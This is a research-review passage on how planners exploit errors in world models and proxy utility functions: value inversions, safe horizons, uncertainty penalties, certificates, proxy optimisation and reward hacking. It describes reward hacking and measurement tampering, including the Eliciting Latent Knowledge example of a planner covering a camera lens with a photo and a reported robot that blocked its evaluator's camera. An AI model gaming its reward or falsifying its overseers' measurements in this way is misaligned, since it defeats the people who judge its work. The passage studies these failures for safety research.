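Researchers call the planner's use of these errors model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the term an exact definition, which concerns policies rather than single actions. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state of the world. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state after an action. Let J_T(π) be the total reward that π would earn on average if T were true, with later rewards counting for less. Two models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

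J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Such a disagreement is a value inversion. For example, if T is reality and T′ is the old map, the highway is a better route than the collapsed bridge in reality but a worse one on the map.

The main theorem is that two models have an inversion on every policy set that contains an open subset, unless one model is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ from it by a sufficiently small amount. Examples include the set of all policies, the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. An earlier theorem about reward functions, by Skalse and colleagues, is a special case.

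The proof compares which small change to a policy's probabilities raises its value fastest under each model. If these two directions differ at some policy in the open subset, then some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. A short step forward and a short step back along that change give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the directions instead agree throughout the open subset, they agree on the whole space, because each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and for such functions agreement on a small patch extends everywhere. The two models are then equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

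This argument gives no lower limit on the size of the inversion, because the steps can be arbitrarily short. The inversion also may not affect the planner's choice, because the planner takes the policy that its model ranks first, and the inverted pair could be two mediocre policies that it would never pick. Restricting the set to near-best policies guarantees an inversion among good options, but choosing the wrong one of two policies that are both within 0.01 of the true best loses at most 0.01. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety. Its theorems also assume finite numbers of states and actions.

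The theorem does not apply to a planner that compares a short list of candidates. A model can be wrong about every candidate and still rank them correctly, as the proxy that halved every true value did. For finite sets of policies, nobody has yet found general conditions for when two models can differ without any inversion in their rankings.

The paper also relates model exploitation to reward hacking, in which the reward function is wrong and the planner's predictions may be right. Every case of exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. In an inverted pair, π is better in the real world but π′ is better under the model. Without changing the real world, one can define a new reward that scores each state and action in proportion to how much more often π′ visits it than π does in the real world. This reward ranks π′ above π in the real world, so it reproduces the model's mistake about that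 pair, though not necessarily its other rankings.

Some errors in the reward function have effects that no error in the transition model could produce. Suppose the right reward function gives 1 for each press of button A, the wrong one gives 1 for each press of button B, and the only policies are "always A" and "always B". A planner with the wrong reward function ranks the policies in the wrong order, even if its transition model is perfect. With the right reward function, no error in the transition model could reverse the ranking, because each policy gets the same reward whatever state follows a press.

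### The safe horizon

To deal with the size of inversions, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* sets a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, each by a margin greater than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this cannot happen as long as the planner's horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ measures the model's error. It is the largest difference, over all states, actions and sets of next states, between the predicted and true probabilities that the next state is in the set. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight given to each step's reward relative to the step before. A planner with γ = 0.9 has a horizon of 10 steps. The horizon measures how far ahead the planner effectively looks, but it is not a cutoff, because later steps still get some weight.

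For ε = 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101. With a model a hundred times as accurate, the planner can plan only about nine times as far ahead. The possible loss grows roughly as the square of the horizon because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

A small example reaches the limit exactly. A machine pays 1 per step until it breaks, and then pays nothing. Button A never breaks the machine, while each press of button B breaks it with probability 0.01. The planner's model swaps the effects of the two buttons. With a horizon of 11, always pressing A is worth 11 and always pressing B is worth 11/1.1 = 10. The planner therefore always presses B, expecting 11 but getting 10 on average.

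The formula usually overestimates how large an inversion can be. In an example with three states and a horizon of 10, it could rule out only inversions larger than 8.79 for one pair of models and 8.52 for another. The largest actual inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, and the pair with the smaller δ had the larger one.

The formula is hard to use because δ is a maximum, not an average. If the map shows one collapsed bridge as intact, the model gives a safe crossing probability 1 when the true probability is 0, so δ is 1. For ε = 1, the safe horizon then falls to 2 steps, however good the rest of the map is. Tests on held-out recordings can't establish δ because they estimate the average error on the kinds of situation recorded.

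### Plausible videos and poor decisions

The theorems do not show how much actual planners lose. Kim and colleagues studied world models that generate a video of the predicted result of a candidate action. The planner favours actions whose videos show a good result. They scored decisions by regret, scaled so that the best available action has regret 0 and a random action has regret 1 on average.

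In one case, a robot arm had to bring its red tip to a target. One model produced a sharp video of the tip arriving, but the chosen action missed. A second model's video showed a blurred, ghosted arm but led to the best available action. The pattern also appeared in a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, where Kim and colleagues ranked decisions by PSNR, a standard measure of how closely a generated video matches the real one. The 22 percent of decisions with the highest PSNR had an average regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the rest. Within any single model, PSNR was practically unrelated to regret, so the gap probably comes from differences between models.

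The amount of relevant data made a larger difference. Kim and colleagues varied the share of recorded clips that departed from a default action, setting it at 25, 5 or 0.5 percent. With the ordinary model at 5 percent, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 lowered regret from 0.45 to 0.30. At 0.5 percent, regret stayed at about 0.75 no matter how many more candidates the planner scored, because more search doesn't correct a model's bias about actions that are rare in its training data.

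### Optimism with and without gradients

Some planners compute which small change to the plan would raise the predicted score fastest and adjust the plan in that direction, instead of sampling action sequences at random. They might find narrow errors that random sampling misses. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that must reach goals without touching hazards. His planner replaces the world model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the simpler problem exactly, and repeats. Its main version starts from a plan found by sampling. He compared it with two sampling methods, CEM and MPPI.

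For each executed plan, Younger subtracted the return the robot received from the return the model had predicted. The predictions were too high for every planner, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. By comparison, the main version earned an average of 2.34 per episode at 20 steps. The main version's overestimate was within the range of the sampling methods at 10 and 20 steps and only 0.02 above it at 30, and Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more than they did. The version without a sampled start had the largest overestimate at 20 and 30 steps.

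Much of the optimism may come not from selection but from the estimate the planner adds for rewards beyond its horizon. Younger deliberately fitted that estimate to the better actions in the data, so he expected it to be too high. The experiment gives no figure for an unoptimised plan, which would be needed to separate the two causes. It also covers only two tasks, with two-dimensional actions and one trained model per setting.

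The model predicted safety fairly well. With a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, the main version's robot touched a hazard within the planned horizon after about 1 in 2,500 of the steps whose plan the model rated safe, and after about 1 in 33 of the others. For each planner, between 93 and 98 percent of violations followed a plan that the model had rated unsafe. In those cases the model's prediction was correct, but the planner had no fallback.

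### Shorter horizons

The safe-horizon formula suggests planning fewer steps ahead, which Jiang and three co-authors had recommended in 2015 for models trained on little data. This remedy assumes that what happens after the last step matters little or is covered by another estimate. Without such an estimate, a driver who looks only ten minutes ahead will take a fast road even if it leads to a closed ferry port.

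In Younger's results, longer horizons made the planners more optimistic, as the theory would suggest, but also made every planner safer. He trained a separate world model for each horizon, so the improvement in safety may be due to the models rather than the longer plans.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Another approach is to lower the score of any candidate whose outcome the model can't predict reliably. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for learning from fixed recordings. MOReL sends every highly uncertain transition to an artificial end state, so that plans through unknown territory look bad. MOPO instead subtracts an amount proportional to the estimated uncertainty, which gives the score

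S(a) − λ · u(a),

where u(a) is the uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the planner is. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the flawed one scored 10 and the best ordinary one 4.58, so the flawed one's penalty must be larger by more than 5.42.

Both methods assume that u(a) is large where the error is large. A common way to estimate u(a) is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. But the models can all make the same mistake, particularly if the data contain it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that the paper on COMBO, a later method in this line, reported cases in which explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

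Kim and colleagues tested several cautious rules of this kind. These are the average regrets over four tasks, by share of clips that depart from the default action:

| Planner | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Ordinary model, with 300 extra clips in the 0.5% setting | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Average score minus a multiple of its spread | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
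| Worst of several predictions for each action | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Cautious estimate from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |

The cautious rules also had the 300 extra clips, so the second row is the fair comparison. Compared with that row, the two rules that use a single model did slightly worse in every column, and the ten-model rule did slightly better in two. The ordinary planner already gives less weight to actions that are rare in the data, and further penalties may add little, so these results don't show that caution is useless.

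Penalties helped more in Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall. Penalising disagreement among five models raised the success of the final plan from 39 to 61 percent, even though all five had learned from data with the wrong positions. With the team's own "round-trip check", success reached 76 percent. In this check, a small extra network estimates how much action must have happened between two consecutive predicted states, and the planner lowers the plan's score if the plan contains a different amount. On Wall, a plan with overlarge actions fails the check because the predicted movement is too small for them.

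The check assumes that the two states determine the total action between them. This is nearly true when the actions in a block add up to a movement. It is less true of Reacher, a task in which torques drive a jointed arm, and success there rose only from 37 to 41 percent. The check did not significantly raise success for the planners that rarely lost a working plan, and for one of them success fell from 67 to 52 percent.

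Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, change the model instead of the score. They look for small disturbances to the recorded actions and states that make the model's predictions as bad as possible, then train the model on the disturbed examples. The predicted score then varies more smoothly with the actions, which makes the search more stable. The approach relies on those disturbances resembling the errors a planner would find.

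### Certificates

A certificate is a test of whether the data are good enough for the decision at hand. The one that Kim and colleagues propose compares the planner with each fixed action b:

certificate for b = predicted gain over always taking b − m · D.

Here m is the model's estimated error, and D measures how differently the planner and the fixed rule use the actions, with more weight on actions that are rare in the recordings. If the planner always takes action a and the fixed rule always takes action b, D is √(1/q_a + 1/q_b), where q_a and q_b are the shares of recordings that contain each action. If the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every b, no fixed action should beat the planner by more than the size of that tolerance.

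Suppose m is 0.02 and the model predicts a gain of 0.1. If the planner's action and the other action each appear in 25 percent of the recordings, D is about 2.8 and the deduction is 0.06, which is less than the predicted gain, so the decision passes. If the planner's action appears in only 0.5 percent and the other in 50 percent, D is about 14.2 and the deduction is 0.28, so the decision fails even though the predicted gain is the same.

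In the block-pushing simulation, the certificate passed 22 percent of decisions. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The pass rate was 37 percent in the setting with the most varied data and 4 percent in the setting with the least varied data.

Kim and colleagues built CURE, a method that uses the test to determine when to reweight the training data, average more predictions or collect new recordings. Its average regrets in the three settings of the table were 0.385, 0.178 and 0.107, lower than in any other row. New recordings helped most where data were scarcest. In the block-pushing task, 300 clips of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Collecting 300 clips where the model was most uncertain cut it only to 0.38, as did adding 300 from the original source, so the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which data were missing.

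The certificate is valid only if nothing outside the recorded scene influenced both the action and the outcome, a condition that the lane example violates. When this condition fails, a wrong choice can be certified even if data are plentiful. The estimate of m also comes from recordings of the same kind, which contain few examples of rare actions. For individual decisions, the guarantee compares the chosen action only with actions that the data cover adequately, so an unrecorded action could be much better. Filling that gap requires carrying out the missing actions and recording the results, which is easy with blocks on a table but can be dangerous where a bad action does lasting harm.

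## How are errors in the utility function exploited?

A planner that predicts every outcome perfectly can still choose badly if its utility function leaves out something people value. Suppose a school has ten hours a week to divide between arithmetic and reading. The true value of a timetable with x hours of arithmetic and y hours of reading is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of a subject helps less than the one before. But the school tests only arithmetic, and its planner scores a timetable by ln x alone.

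| Arithmetic, x | Reading, y | Score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 | −1.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 | 2.3 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 4.6 |

Moving the first four hours from reading to arithmetic raises both the score and the true value. After that, the true value falls but the score keeps rising. The last step in the table takes about five minutes a week from reading, which adds only 0.009 to the score and lowers the true value by 2.29.

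The error of a timetable is −ln y. With ten hours to share out, the error rises whenever the score does, so it isn't noise, and a stronger search finds worse timetables. If the planner draws timetables at random, the highest x averages 9 hours among 9 timetables, 9.9 among 99, and 9.99 among 999.

### Competition for a shared resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value. The attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another. The planner's utility function increases with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.

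Their first theorem is that if the planner's changes to the world settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the planner could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that it counts, so the state would not be final.

Reaching the floor may do little harm. A second theorem says when the true value must eventually fall below any level one cares to name, whatever search algorithm the planner uses. It has two conditions:

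- For every level, the set of affordable states worth at least that much is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change to the world in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Diminishing returns are a common reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the value gained per unit of cost shrinks toward zero for each attribute, as long as values and costs simply add up and no attribute becomes almost free. The timetable behaves this way, since reading can shrink toward zero hours and ln y has no lower limit. (Strictly, the theorem covers only utility functions that are also defined for negative amounts.)

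### When a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth makes two objections to the compactness condition. The first is that the condition can hold without any harm occurring. Suppose the law requires two hours of reading a week. The planner then stops at eight hours of arithmetic and two of reading, which has a true value of 2.77. A school that started with one hour of arithmetic and nine of reading is better off, because its old timetable had a true value of 2.20.

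Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can fail with those functions too. For instance, xy/(1 + xy) ranks the timetables exactly as ln x + ln y does but always lies between 0 and 1. It rises from 0.90 at one hour of arithmetic to 0.96 at five, then drops to 0.09 at 9.99. The planner's choice is as bad as before, but the loss in utility can't exceed 1.

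He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which it sits at its floor is worse than today's.

By the first theorem, the planner's final state is not the best one if Minimal Balance holds, and is worse than the starting point if Actual Balance holds. With the two-hour rule, Minimal Balance holds because the best timetable has five hours of each subject. The planner's timetable falls short of that one by 0.45, so measuring reading as well could raise the true value by at most that much. Actual Balance fails if the school starts with one hour of arithmetic, and the planner then raises the true value, but it holds if the school starts with five hours, and the same planner with the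 same utility function then lowers the true value from 3.22 to 2.77.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because there is usually some reason for the way things are, and a world with none of some valued attribute is likely to be worse than the present one. This seems right for attributes that people already look after, but less so where the present state is very bad. Both conditions describe only the end of the process and don't specify when the true value starts to fall. A planner that stops early may increase the true value without ever reducing it.

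Maximising a proxy is harmless in several other cases. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes share five units, the second is worth twice as much per unit as the first, and the proxy counts only the second. The planner puts all five units into the second attribute, which is also the best choice under the true utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy is safe if the planner can't change the omitted attributes and the proxy weighs the others correctly. If the school fixed reading at five hours and let the planner fill only the remaining five, more arithmetic would always be better.

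A utility function can also go wrong by rewarding something that has no value in itself. Suppose a courier robot earns 100 for each delivery and needs a hundred steps to make one, so it averages 1 per step. To encourage the robot to load its van, the designer adds a reward of 5 for every step spent loading. The highest-scoring plan is then to load forever and deliver nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about an example with this structure, in which rewarding the means one-twentieth as much as the goal is enough to keep the planner from pursuing the goal.

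### Hackable pairs of reward functions

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an improvement under one reward function can be a deterioration under another. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if one policy in the set earns more on average than another under the first function but less under the second (a value inversion). In this setting the predictions are correct, and only the rewards differ.

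Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If its reward function omits only the kitchen, that function and the true one form an unhackable pair, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If the function counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although those two are worth 2. A robot whose battery lasts for either job but not both would clean the attic.

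Roughly, an omission is safe here if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the function counts. Wrong weights can cause the same problem. Counting every room as 1 is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If a policy set instead contains an open subset, any two reward functions are hackable on it, with the same two exceptions as for world models, but for a simpler reason. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. When policies are plotted by these visit counts, those of equal value lie on parallel flat surfaces. If two reward functions tilt these surfaces differently, a small change in policy can raise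 one value and lower the other.

Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. They acknowledge, however, that a hackable reward function need not lead to any hacking. Their definition of hackability also covers policies that are much better than their proxy score suggests, such as one that makes a dishwashing robot solve climate change. Optimizing for clean dishes is unlikely to find such a policy.

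For any finite set of policies, every reward function provably has a non-trivial partner that ranks the policies differently without making the pair hackable. One can find it by gradually changing the original function into its negative and stopping when two policies that the original ranked differently first tie. The resulting function treats those two policies as equal but doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

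*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the original theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, the visit counts always lie on a line, and a second reward function can only rank the policies the same way, the opposite way or equally, so no suitable second reward function exists. The correction makes little practical difference. A more important limit is that the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, and the proxy a designer writes down may not be safe.

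### Proxies defined by correlation

Since Skalse and colleagues' definition makes nearly every imperfect proxy hackable on large policy sets, it doesn't distinguish a sensible proxy from an absurd one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do so with a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind. In the notation used here, a score S is a proxy for the true value V if

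r = E[(S − S̄)(V − V̄)] / (σ_S · σ_V) > 0.

The averages S̄ and V̄, the standard deviations σ_S and σ_V, and the expectation E are all taken over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. The correlation condition excludes a score that is the negative of the true value, since its correlation is −1, but allows the score to be badly wrong in situations the base policy never reaches.

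Suppose schools have chosen anywhere between one and five hours of arithmetic, all equally often. In that range the test score and the true value rise together, so ln x qualifies as a proxy. The average true value of these timetables is 2.94. Beyond five hours the true value falls, but it stays above that average until about 7.45 hours. By this definition, a planner that maximises ln x therefore starts hacking when it goes past about 7.45 hours.

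Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model trained with a learned reward. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars influence the flow of human-driven traffic. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. In all four settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but when the researchers optimised the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

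A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to maximise. In the earlier example where one candidate in a thousand is flawed, the correlation between score and true value across random candidates is about 0.65, compared with 0.71 if none are flawed. Yet the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a true value of −2.3 on average, compared with about 0 for a random candidate.

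### Scoring a record of the outcome

Many utility functions score a record of the outcome, such as a camera image, rather than the outcome itself. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, gives the standard example. A planner controls a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each candidate plan, and people check whether the diamond is still there in the predicted video. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens would pass, even if a thief then took the diamond.

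Suppose one plan locks the doors and keeps the diamond safe in 99 of 100 break-ins. Its score, the chance that the camera shows a diamond at the end, is 0.99. Another plan leaves the doors alone and puts a photograph of the diamond over the lens. It scores 1, because the image shows a diamond whether or not the thief succeeds. The planner chooses the photograph because it predicts the image perfectly. With a worse prediction function that couldn't work out the photograph's effect, it might have locked the doors.

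Let r(a) be the real outcome of plan a, and let c(r(a)) be the image that the camera records of it. The planner computes U(c(r(a))), but the true value is W(r(a)). Two plans that produce the same image must get the same score, even if one saves the diamond and the other loses it. Rewriting U doesn't help as long as U depends only on the image, and neither does predicting the image more accurately.

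The failure therefore can't be attributed to either function alone. The prediction function correctly forecasts the record, and the utility function would be right about every record from a camera that showed the vault accurately. The fault is in the record passed between them. If the image is treated as the outcome, the prediction is correct and the whole error falls in the second bracket of the earlier split. If the state of the vault is treated as the outcome and the image as a prediction about it, the error falls in the first bracket.

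*All I know is Goodhart* formally models the true objective and its proxy as two functions, so that one can be subtracted from the other. A reader of the post similarly commented on this model that people often have access to what they value only through a measurement, and that they need another measurement to check the first.

Skalse and colleagues mention a simple real case in which a robot placed itself between a camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, causing the model that evaluated it to give a wrong result. They also note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state description included the effects of tampering. For the vault, the utility function would need an input that indicates whether something covers the lens. A second camera could supply that information, but the planner would then score plans by two images, and any plan that falsified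 both would still get the highest score.

To predict the video correctly, the prediction function may well have to compute where the diamond is. Christiano and his co-authors asked how to train a system to report such information. This is hard because people can check the answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that tells the truth is as accurate as one that says whatever a person watching the video would believe, so training doesn't separate them. The two give different answers when the lens is covered, which is when the question matters most.

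### A more complete utility function

Adding the missing attributes to the utility function helps in some cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a feed of recommended posts with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a planner that counts only two of them raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. A planner that counts three reaches a total of 17.3.

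The gain depends on how low an omitted attribute can fall. If it can fall far enough, the second theorem applies whether the utility function covers 1 attribute out of 100 or 99, and the planner depletes the attributes that the function omits.

Designers could also revise the utility function as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend a score that counts the attributes that currently add the most true value per unit of resources. They prove that small changes that raise this score also raise the true value, if the planner doesn't waste resources. When the school teaches one hour of arithmetic and nine of reading, an extra hour of arithmetic is worth far more than an extra hour of reading, so ln x is a good score to start with. At five hours of each, an extra hour of either is worth the same, and the school should stop or choose another score. Neth replies that this requires people to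 know how much each attribute matters in each state, and if they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy.

He prefers a more modest rule: maximise the best available proxy, watch how things are going overall, and stop when they get worse. This can still fail if the damage is delayed or has other possible causes. The school might not notice for years that its pupils read badly, and might then attribute the problem to phone use.

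### An uncertain utility function

Another reply is that the planner should treat its utility function as possibly wrong. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four co-authors proposed in 2017, does this by treating the function the designers wrote as evidence of what they want. The planner considers many possible true utility functions W and weights each one by

P(W | U) ∝ P(U | W) · P(W).

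Here P(W) is how plausible W was beforehand. P(U | W) is high if maximising the written function U would have produced good results, as judged by W, in the environment the designers had in mind. U is therefore strong evidence about W in environments like that one and weak evidence about W in others.

Suppose designers write a utility function for a delivery robot at a site with paths and lawns. The function has terms for minutes taken and damage to grass, but not for flower beds, because the site has none. At a new site, the robot can reach the door in 6 minutes across a flower bed or in 10 by the path. Values of −100, 0 and +100 for crossing a bed are all equally consistent with what the designers wrote, since none of them would have changed anything at the old site.

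If the robot gives the three values equal weight, they average zero. The expected utility is then −6 across the bed and −10 by the path, so the robot drives over the flowers, just as it would without any uncertainty. To avoid this, it needs a cautious rule as well as uncertainty, such as judging each route by its worst case. Crossing the bed then has a utility of −106, so the robot takes the path. If the bed turns out not to matter, the robot has wasted 4 minutes.

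This kind of caution can give the robot little reason to prefer one route to another. Almost every route at a new site passes something the designers never considered, such as a bench or a different kind of gravel. If each of these might be worth −100, almost every route has a very bad worst case. The method also covers only features that the planner represents, so a robot that doesn't distinguish flower beds from bare soil can't assign flower beds a separate, uncertain value.

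Averaging over the flower bed is an instance of the symmetry argument in *All I know is Goodhart*, in which a planner that considers errors in either direction equally likely still maximises the proxy. The post goes on to argue that people are rarely so ignorant. In its example, a factory wants nails and its proxy counts straight pieces of metal. Full symmetry would mean that the owner is just as likely to want twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which is an absurd thing to want. Any information that breaks the symmetry can change the planner's choice. If the planner knows that some default action d is truly better than the top-scored action t, then

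e(t) − e(d) > S(t) − S(d).

If t is actually worse than d, the overestimate of t must exceed the overestimate of d by more than the gap between their scores. Stronger search widens that gap, so learning that t is worse rules out more possible error functions for a more powerful planner. But this applies only to t, so in the timetable example, learning that 9.99 hours of arithmetic is worse than five doesn't by itself rule out 9.98 hours.

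Even an agent with more detailed knowledge may not be able to tell when to stop. A comment on the post gives an example in which the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x + y can't exceed 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x to 10 lifts the true value from 22 to 30. Raising x further to 20 forces y down to 0 and lowers the true value to 20. An agent that knew exactly one attribute was missing and that everything was linear would still need to know how much the missing attribute matters and what the limit on x + y is.

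## What does harder search do in experiments, and what limits the damage?

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained scorers on comparisons of robot behaviour, had a planner choose actions using them, and recorded the true value of its choices as they made it search harder. In the worst case, a simulated robot arm opened a drawer in 10 of 10 runs when it imitated demonstrations, but failed in 20 of 20 when it searched hard for high-scoring plans. The paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

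### A planner built around a cloned policy

The planner starts from a cloned policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. It then uses Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), one of the two sampling methods in Younger's comparison. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. Work out what the cloned policy would do over the next 20 steps.
2. Make 256 candidates by adding random noise to that plan.
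3. Simulate each candidate, let the scorer rate every step, and add up the ratings to get the candidate's score S.
4. Give each candidate a weight proportional to exp(S/λ), where λ is a setting called the temperature.
5. Average the 256 plans by weight, carry out the first action of the average, and start again.

The temperature λ sets the search strength. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search. If two candidates' scores differ by 1, the better one gets 1.4 times the weight of the other in gentle search and over 10^43 times the weight in hard search, so hard search in effect picks the highest-scoring of the 256 candidates. At a very high temperature, which they call uniform averaging, all candidates have the same weight and the scorer has no influence.

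The planner simulates its candidates with the same physics program that then moves the robot, so its predictions for those 20 steps are exact. The first bracket of the error, which covers wrong predictions, is therefore zero, and any error the planner exploits must come from the scorer. As a control, Bakshi and Bose also gave the planner a perfect scorer, which uses the true reward. Any loss with the perfect scorer must come from the noise or from looking only 20 steps ahead.

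The learned scorers are small networks that learn from pairs of recorded segments. For each pair, a labeller picks the better segment, and training adjusts the scorer so that the two total scores predict the choice:

P(first segment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)).

An answer of "can't tell" counts as a probability of one half, which pulls the two scores together.

Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs for two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and agreed with the true ranking on 73 and 64 percent of them, respectively. For the robot arm, a deliberately unreliable program labelled up to 2,000 pairs per task and agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88 percent. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred arm pairs themselves, watching two clips side by side in random order. They were right on nearly 98 percent of the drawer pairs where they chose a winner.

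### Harder search, lower returns

The table gives the average true return per episode. The arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate to a goal, with a scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels or 300 human ones.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Uniform averaging | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
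| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

With the human labels, gentle search did no harm, and the drawer opened in all 20 runs. With harder search, at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs and the return fell to 216, 76 percent less than the cloned policy earned. The same planner reached a return of 1,090 with the perfect scorer, so hard search is an advantage when the scores are right. Adding the second author's labels, which brought the total to 500, didn't help.

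More labels helped on only one of the two arm tasks. With 2,000 synthetic labels, going from gentle to hard search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but lowered it on the plate task from 977 to 319. Human labels weren't always worse than synthetic ones. On the plate task, the return from hard search was 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs.

The results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, are weaker evidence against the learned scorer. Even with the perfect scorer, return fell from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search. This happened because at low temperatures the robot fell over before the end of most episodes, and a 20-step plan was too short to include the fall. With the learned scorer, return under hard search was 356, only 40 lower, which is about the size of the statistical error.

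Search helped on a third arm task, opening a window, where the return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, depending on the number of labels. Adding noise to the cloned plan lowered the return only slightly on this task, and selection raised it by more than that. On the other tasks the noise lowered the return more, and the learned scorers recovered only part of the loss. Search made no clear difference on a further task, pressing a button.

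Most of these figures average 10 or 20 runs, and the groups of 10 combine five versions of a scorer with only two start positions. Chance is unlikely to explain 0 successes in 20 runs against 10 in 10, but it could explain many of the smaller differences. All the robots are simulated, and the human labels for the arm come from two people on two tasks.

Bakshi and Bose tested whether the effect depended on the exact simulator or on the scorer's inputs. When the planner used a learned world model instead of the simulator, hard search with a learned scorer still lowered the return on the drawer from 842 to 650, while the perfect scorer reached 1,013. A scorer trained on camera images ranked held-out pairs about as well as the ordinary scorer, but under hard search the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs.

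### Why the accuracy test gave no warning

Developers usually test a scorer on labelled pairs held out of training. On this test, the scorers were right 75 to 97 percent of the time. The scorer trained on the human drawer labels was the most accurate but the worst to plan with.

Bakshi and Bose then tested the scorers on the planner's own candidates. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the 256 candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. If both quantities follow bell curves, a scorer with that correlation puts about 52 of 100 random pairs in the right order. The Hopper scorer's ratings of single steps in the labelled data, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true rewards, but the correlation was 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

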